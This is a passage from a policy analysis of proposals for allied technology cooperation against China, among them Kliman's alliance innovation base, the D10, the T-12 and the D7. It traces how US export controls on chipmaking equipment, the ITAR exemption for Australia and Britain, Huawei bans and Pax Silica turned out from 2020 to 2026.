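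*Common Code* partly addresses this last point by giving the EU a seat. But the EU would have no vote, while France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands would vote on some subjects that EU law already governs. The T-12 proposal favors leaving the EU out altogether, on the grounds that including it would complicate matters.

A better reply is that a club can begin with the subjects on which its members agree. Rasser and colleagues put supply chains and export controls first and left privacy and data flows for later. A restatement of the T-12 proposal in Le Grand Continent (2021) pointed to the members' long record of trust and collaboration. That record comes largely from defence and economic policy, so we cannot infer from it whether France and the United States can agree on how to regulate Google. Such disputes are less of a problem for Kliman's design, because two governments can develop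 a sensor together while they argue about online privacy.

Feldstein's remaining objection was that the United States had no settled technology policy of its own. President Trump had just tried to ban the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat by executive order, and the two parties were fighting over how to regulate social media. This objection applies to Kliman's plan at least as strongly as to the proposed clubs, since only Washington can grant the plan's rewards.

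Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in Delhi, had made a more specific case against the D10 in June in *D10 or Bust?* (Ray, 2020). She showed how little its members agreed on 5G, the one subject it was supposed to address. Australia, Japan and the United States had banned Chinese suppliers, and Britain and France had restricted them. The other five allowed them into their networks or at least into trials.

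Ray also did not think that either way of creating a rival to Huawei would work soon. A new company could hardly match Ericsson's 24,000 research staff, let alone Huawei's 96,000. Money for existing suppliers inside the D10 would go mostly to American and South Korean companies, which would not appeal to an Indian government that wanted self-reliance. She concluded that hostility to China might not be enough to hold the group together. Canada and India had serious disputes with Beijing, but she warned that threats from supposed partners who did not understand their concerns would not produce a strong alliance.

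The members' policies soon moved closer together. Britain banned Huawei from its 5G networks in July, and India began looking for ways to limit Chinese technology investment after a deadly clash on the border. In *Two New Democratic Coalitions on 5G and AI Technologies*, Basu and Sherman (2020) thought this gave the D10 better prospects in August than six months earlier. They still doubted that all ten countries had the money and the will to replace Huawei, and they expected joint work in standards bodies to achieve more in the long run than national bans.

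Britain's reversal also complicates Ray's warning about threats, because American pressure worked in that case. British ministers explained the ban by pointing to new American sanctions, which had made Huawei a less dependable supplier. But the pressure worked by changing what Britain could safely buy, and years of joint research require a more willing partner. Kliman, who wanted rewards as well as pressure, would have agreed with most of Ray's argument.

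### Rivalry with China and cooperation on AI

Some critics objected to technology blocs altogether. Graham Webster and Justin Sherman argued in *The Fall and Rise of Techno Globalism* (2021) that a lasting technological divide would be costly and impractical. They also thought it dangerous, because rivals that do not depend on each other show less restraint, which makes a serious confrontation more likely. One respondent to the *Common Code* survey called technological decoupling contrary to European interests and wanted agreements on standards "with China, not against China".

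The clubs' supporters did not want a complete break with China. Rasser and his co-authors rejected total decoupling as unworkable and proposed "managed interdependence" instead. In Axios' *How democracies can push back on China's growing tech dominance*, Rasser said democracies should aim to outcompete China and spend less effort on blocking it. Cohen and Fontaine expected China and Russia to treat the T-12 as a threat, but thought failing to cooperate would harm democracies more. They were willing to work with both countries on AI safety to a limited extent.

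This is a rather grudging offer. China would discuss AI safety with a group that also planned to deny it the machines for making advanced chips, and might well suspect that safety was another excuse to hold it back. Basu and Sherman saw a similar difficulty with the Global Partnership on AI, a forum that Western governments and a few others founded in June 2020. They advised it to consider at least some engagement with China and Russia if it wanted to influence norms worldwide. Still, the Cold War suggests that the two policies can coexist, since Washington and Moscow signed several arms control treaties while the CoCom embargo was in force.

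Gao Feng, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, responded to the D10 by calling for unity and cooperation during the pandemic instead of protectionism, Ray reported. *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, dismissed the D10 as an outdated Cold War idea that politicised technology. Ray replied that Beijing had politicised 5G itself. Chinese officials had reportedly threatened Indian companies with "reverse sanctions", and the Chinese ambassador in Berlin had warned of consequences if Germany excluded Huawei. Her reply answers the complaint about politics but does not address whether rival blocs would make a conflict more likely.

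That worry also applies to Kliman's web. China loses access to the same machines whether three governments restrict them quietly or ten announce the restrictions at a summit. But the web does not present the restrictions as a contest between political systems, which makes it easier for countries such as Israel to take part and perhaps easier for Beijing to tolerate.

### A club without the United States

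In 2026, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former Danish prime minister and NATO secretary general, revived the idea of a club, this time without the United States. He proposed a "Democracies 7" at that year's Copenhagen Democracy Summit, as Democracy Without Borders' *Former NATO chief proposes D7 format for middle power democracies* (2026) reported. Its founders would be Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which together produce about 30 percent of the world's output. An article for the Lowy Institute quoted Rasmussen telling the summit that the United States "no longer has the will to lead".

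In *After the Rupture*, Rasmussen gave the D7 some of the same tasks as the earlier clubs, including common technical standards, export controls and joint investment in AI. He replaced consensus with a super-majority, so four of the seven members could act against the wishes of the rest. He answered the charge that such clubs divide the world into blocs by saying that autocracies already cooperate and that China already puts economic pressure on democracies one at a time.

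On export controls, the D7 would face the reverse of the problem Kliman describes, because American toolmakers could take over Chinese customers that Dutch and Japanese companies gave up. Rasmussen left open the possibility of the United States joining, but he designed the group to work without it.

Rasmussen's most original proposal is an "Economic Article 5", named after NATO's promise of mutual defence. If China boycotted one member's goods, the others would open their markets to those goods and could retaliate together. The Lowy Institute's article described the Pacific trade agreement's survival after America left in 2017 as encouraging. But that agreement gave its members better access to one another's markets, whereas under Rasmussen's proposal South Korea, for instance, would risk its own sales to China to help New Zealand.

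If governments accepted that risk, a club could help members facing Chinese retaliation in a way that Kliman's web could not. His rewards would not have helped Norway find new buyers for its salmon during the Chinese boycott. An ally that expects retaliation needs to know beforehand which countries will help it, so a fixed list of members is an advantage.

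## What the Biden administration adopted and how it has worked

Joe Biden became president in January 2021, ten months after Kliman and colleagues published their report. Over the next four years his administration set up several small groups of allies, persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and exempted two allies from most American arms export licensing requirements. These steps resemble Kliman's proposals, but it is much harder to show that his work caused any of them.

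### Kliman's influence

The public record offers little direct evidence of Kliman's influence on the administration, such as an official document that relies on the alliance innovation base. The German Marshall Fund (GMF), where he became a senior vice president in October 2025, credits his work with shaping how the United States adapted its alliances and with informing new policy tools against China. But this credit comes from his employer's profile of him, which names no law or decision that he influenced.

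The Biden administration's link to a different report, *Agile Alliances*, is better documented. A research centre at Georgetown University published that report a month before Kliman's. In *Can Biden Rally the Powerful Democracies?*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Jones (2021) described Biden's aim as "collective defense by the democracies in the technological/industrial world". Jones found early versions of this idea in what Biden's advisers had written before they took office, and cited *Agile Alliances*. Tarun Chhabra, who co-wrote that report, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology, as Brookings announced.

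At least six of Kliman's twelve co-authors on the 2019 report to Congress joined the Biden administration. CNAS (2021) listed four of them: Ely Ratner and Susanna Blume at the Pentagon, Elizabeth Rosenberg at the Treasury and Peter Harrell at the National Security Council. Rush Doshi became a China director at the council, and Daleep Singh a deputy national security adviser. Ratner, the report's lead author, directed the Pentagon's China Task Force and then became Assistant Secretary of Defense for Indo-Pacific Security Affairs, according to the Department of Defense's *Ely S. Ratner*. Kliman led teams at the State Department at some point, though GMF gives no dates or office.

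These appointments put people who knew the proposals in a position to act on them. But Biden may have chosen these people because they already agreed with him, so the appointments don't show that the proposals changed anyone's mind. Harrell and Chhabra were closer than Ratner to decisions on chip export controls. The Commerce Department writes most of those controls and the White House, where Harrell and Chhabra worked, coordinates them, while Ratner's office dealt with defence relations in Asia.

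The policy's resemblance to Kliman's proposals is the weakest evidence of his influence, because many people were proposing similar things. In April 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn published a Brookings paper on keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. In March 2021 a congressionally created commission on artificial intelligence also recommended working with Japan and the Netherlands on equipment controls. Either could have led to the later policy without Kliman.

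Biden did the opposite of what Kliman wanted on one important point, the Buy American Act. Kliman and his co-authors had hoped Congress would relax the act for allies that protected technology. In 2021 the administration instead proposed to raise the share of a product's parts that must come from the United States for it to count as American. Jones thought this was hard to reconcile with Biden's claim to lead an alliance, and wanted joint supply chains with allies.

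Kliman and colleagues recommended that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, open permanent offices abroad. In 2025 the Navy called Kliman up as a reserve officer to advance the unit's partnerships with other countries.

### Several forums and no club

The Diplomat's *What Would a US-Led Global Technology Alliance Look Like?* (2021) observed that many proposals called for uniting technologically advanced democracies but few explained how. The Biden administration used several forums, each with its own members and agenda, instead of settling on any of these proposals.

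The US-EU Trade and Technology Council first met in Pittsburgh in September 2021, with ten working groups on subjects such as export controls, standards and secure supply chains. It produced an early warning system for chip shortages, a way to exchange information on chip subsidies and a joint plan for assessing AI risks. Its most useful result was probably the working relationship between export control officials, which helped them coordinate restrictions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The council did not create a common policy on China. The Quad, made up of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, set up a working group on critical technologies in March 2021. The group agreed on principles for technology, studied chip supply chains and supported a small project in Palau to build a mobile network with equipment from several suppliers.

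The Biden administration also worked with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in the "Chip 4", and with Australia and Britain in AUKUS, a defence pact. Biden's Summit for Democracy came closest to a club, but it invited more than a hundred governments and technology was only part of its agenda. Its 2023 meeting launched a code of conduct on export controls and human rights. According to CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), the code still needed a body to coordinate it.

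This pattern is much closer to Kliman's web than to the D10 or the T-12. Jones reported that even close allies disliked the idea of a club of democracies, partly because they feared it would raise tensions with China and narrow the coalition. The web had drawbacks too. In his April *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Rasser (2023) complained that none of the forums included all the relevant countries. The Chip 4, for example, left out the Netherlands. He added that even the American bureaucracy struggled to manage so many dialogues, and that smaller governments had fewer staff to send.

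Rasser still wanted a standing alliance to replace many of these groups. His criticism has some merit, but the most important agreement of the period needed only three governments, which reached it in private talks outside these forums.

### Controls on chipmaking equipment

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, supercomputer technology, and equipment for factories making advanced chips. It also barred Americans from servicing equipment in those factories without a licence. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had announced that the United States would seek as large a lead over China as possible, where previously it had sought only to keep a relative lead.

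Kliman and his co-authors had advised Washington to agree on equipment controls with Tokyo first and then approach The Hague. The administration instead acted alone and then asked the Japanese and Dutch governments to follow. They agreed in January 2023 and published their rules over the next few months.

| Government | In force from | Equipment covered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2022 | Machines for Chinese factories making advanced chips, and servicing by Americans |
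| Japan | July 2023 | 23 kinds of equipment, including machines for cleaning, coating, etching and lithography |
| Netherlands | September 2023 | The better immersion lithography machines and some coating equipment |

Lithography machines project a circuit pattern onto silicon. The Dutch government had kept the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019. Immersion machines are the previous generation. A factory can make fairly advanced chips with them if it exposes each layer several times, but this is slower and wastes more chips. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rules named China, which made them easier to defend to the Chinese government.

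Later assessments supported Kliman's central claim about leakage. CNAS judged in 2023 that Washington needed Japan and the Netherlands to restrict Chinese access effectively, and Rasser told the commission that long-term success would depend heavily on how far the two countries went. Kliman's advice about sequence was less well supported, since both allies joined after Washington had acted and without the package of rewards he thought they would need. Rasser nonetheless warned that seeking support afterwards was "not a sustainable way of operating".

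The delay gave Chinese chipmakers between nine and eleven months to order machines that Japan and the Netherlands were about to restrict, and they bought heavily. In *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), the US House committee on competition with China reported that Chinese customers spent $38 billion in 2024 on equipment from the five largest American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and about 39 percent of the five companies' sales. Much of this equipment was for making older kinds of chips, which the three governments had never meant to stop. The committee also found that Japanese and Dutch companies could sell to some Chinese firms that American companies could not. The committee wanted tougher controls, but this finding fits the leakage argument well.

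The United States and its allies continued to disagree over export controls. During 2024 American officials pressed Japan and the Netherlands to stop their companies from servicing chipmaking machines already in China. In September Bloomberg reported that Beijing had threatened to retaliate against Japan, and that Toyota feared losing access to minerals it needed for cars. That month the Dutch government took back licensing decisions on two older models of immersion lithography machine, which Washington had been controlling through its own rules.

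In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended American controls to more equipment made abroad, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had comparable rules. South Korean and Singaporean exporters got no exemption. The exemption was close to Kliman's bargain, in which countries that protect technology better face lighter American regulation. But it only spared Japan and the Netherlands a new American restriction, and did nothing to replace the Chinese customers their toolmakers had lost.

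The controls' cost to American companies is easier to measure than how much they slowed China. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani, Han and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that American suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value when their Chinese customers came under export controls, and then had lower profits, less bank credit and fewer employees. The suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that the controls did not target, and did not replace the customers they lost with new ones at home or in friendly countries. This supports Kliman's point that the country imposing controls bears a cost, but the study covers a broad range of American controls and does not test whether joint controls work better.

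Researchers can't isolate the effect of the allied controls by looking at China's progress in AI either. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, partly because Chinese factories lack the best machines, but it would probably be behind even without controls. American limits on selling Nvidia's chips also affect Chinese data centres, whatever Japan or the Netherlands does. Model quality depends on algorithms and data as well as chips, and Chinese developers can use chips they bought before the rules or rent chips abroad. Rasser cited a *Financial Times* report that Chinese organisations were already reaching restricted Nvidia chips through cloud services in 2023. To measure what the allies added, a researcher would have to estimate what China could have built if the United States alone had restricted equipment.

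Chips may also be an unusually favourable case for Kliman's argument. Rasser said that a rival rarely depends on so few foreign suppliers for a technology. He counted 12 competing ways to build the basic unit of a quantum computer, and thought that controls imposed too early could block useful research. In biotechnology, the equipment is cheap and widely available. Even if the members of an alliance agreed completely on these fields, they might find little worth withholding.

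### A partial ITAR Free Zone

In August 2024 the State Department exempted Australia and Britain from most ITAR licences, effective 1 September. Approved companies and government bodies in the three countries can now exchange most defence goods and knowledge without seeking American approval each time. Technologies on an excluded list still need licences. The Australian government expected the change to end licensing for about 70 percent of the American defence exports to Australia that had previously required it.

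The exemption followed Kliman's principle closely, since it gave Australia a specific benefit in exchange for tighter rules. Congress had required the State Department to certify first that the two allies' export controls were comparable to America's. So in 2024 Australia made it a crime to give certain controlled technology to many foreigners without a permit, even inside Australia. Some Australian academics objected that the law would hinder research with foreign colleagues.

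The most likely cause, though, was AUKUS rather than a general plan to reward protection. The three governments had agreed in 2021 to equip Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and to develop other weapons together, and licences were slowing the work. CNAS noted in 2023 that American policymakers had prioritised export controls within the pact.

The zone is also much smaller than the one Kliman described. It leaves out Japan, Israel and Norway, three of the four countries his report studied. Britain and Australia already shared intelligence with Washington and needed little persuasion to distrust China. Their exemption shows that the bureaucratic changes Kliman worried about were possible, but not whether the same offer would win over a reluctant ally.

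### Huawei after March 2020

Britain's decision to ban Huawei, made before Biden took office, is the best example of what the United States could do without an ally's agreement. In May 2020 the Commerce Department required foreign factories to get a licence before using American equipment or software to make chips that Huawei had designed. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best chips, depended on American machines, so the United States could stop the sales without asking Taiwan to pass a law.

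British security officials then reviewed their advice and concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around chips the officials could not vouch for. In July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It expected the change to delay the 5G network by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

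This counts against the broad claim that controls imposed by one country achieve little. They can achieve a lot when every good alternative supplier relies on that country's machines. But in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced chip made by the Chinese company SMIC, and analysts concluded that SMIC had used Dutch immersion machines. The American rule had cut Huawei off from TSMC, but it could not stop a Chinese factory from using equipment already in China, so the outcome then depended on what the Netherlands had sold.

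The European Union moved more slowly than Britain. Its guidelines of January 2020 let each member decide how to treat risky suppliers, and many did little. Germany agreed with its operators in 2024 to remove Chinese parts from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and to replace Chinese software that manages the rest by 2029. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed the kind of binding rule that American officials had wanted six years earlier. The law would require operators across the EU to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers, with three years to do so in mobile networks. It needs the approval of member governments and the European Parliament.

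### Tariffs, chip sales and Pax Silica

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and announced high tariffs on most allies that April. Japan, South Korea and the EU negotiated rates of about 15 percent. Japan also promised $550 billion of investment in the United States and South Korea $350 billion. Kliman had wanted Washington to offer allies better access to its market in return for protecting technology, but these deals left them with worse access than before, despite the investment they promised.

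CSIS's *The Limits of Coercion* reported that allies responded by diversifying their supply chains and expanding other trade agreements. The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs on 20 February 2026, but by then allies already doubted American reliability. At Davos that January, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of "a rupture in the world order", according to CFR's *Middle Powers Take Center Stage*.

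The administration also relaxed its own controls. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, but it allowed them again in July. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Allowing these sales made it harder to ask Dutch and Japanese companies to give up Chinese revenue for the sake of security.

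The Dutch experience in 2025 showed how exposed an ally could be to Chinese retaliation. On 29 September Washington extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, including Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. The next day the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia. It said it was acting on its own concerns about the company's management, though court documents showed that American officials had earlier pressed for a new chief executive. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of basic chips. In November Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year as part of a truce with Beijing, and the Dutch suspended their own order soon afterwards. Kliman's plan offered no way to counter this kind of retaliation, which was no easier for allies to bear when Washington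 was negotiating separately with China.

Trump's officials built a coalition of their own. In December 2025 the State Department announced Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea joined the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates took part in the first meeting. Qatar and the Emirates signed in January 2026, and India in February.

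Pax Silica does not require its members to be democracies. According to an article published by WITA, a Washington trade association, the Gulf monarchies contribute cheap energy and money for data centres, not chips or AI models. The article adds that members accept American assumptions about how quickly to deploy AI and who sets the rules, which Brussels was unwilling or unable to do. On this account, members must have something useful to contribute and be willing to follow Washington's lead.

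Leicht defended this approach in *Forging a Pax Silica*. He argued that shared values had failed to hold alliances together when governments changed, and that mutual dependence would be more reliable as long as allies made something America wanted. The chip controls give him some support, since the Netherlands mattered because of its chipmaking machines rather than because it was a democracy. But dependence did not protect allies from tariffs in 2025, and it can give the stronger partner a reason to demand more.

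Dropping the democratic test departs less from Kliman's proposal than from the T-12, because he chose partners by whether they were allies and whether they were willing to guard technology. Pax Silica has yet to enforce the second condition. Its declaration is not binding and creates no common export controls, so a member can benefit from the group without restricting exports. This matters most in the Gulf, where American officials have worried for years that advanced chips might reach Chinese companies.

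Kliman returned to the subject in 2026, when he became director of a GMF task force on military technology. Its members include former officials and executives from the United States, Europe, Australia and India, and its agenda includes allies' renewed insistence on sovereignty and their disagreements over military uses of AI. Kliman described allied cooperation as having "untapped opportunity coexisting alongside new areas of friction".
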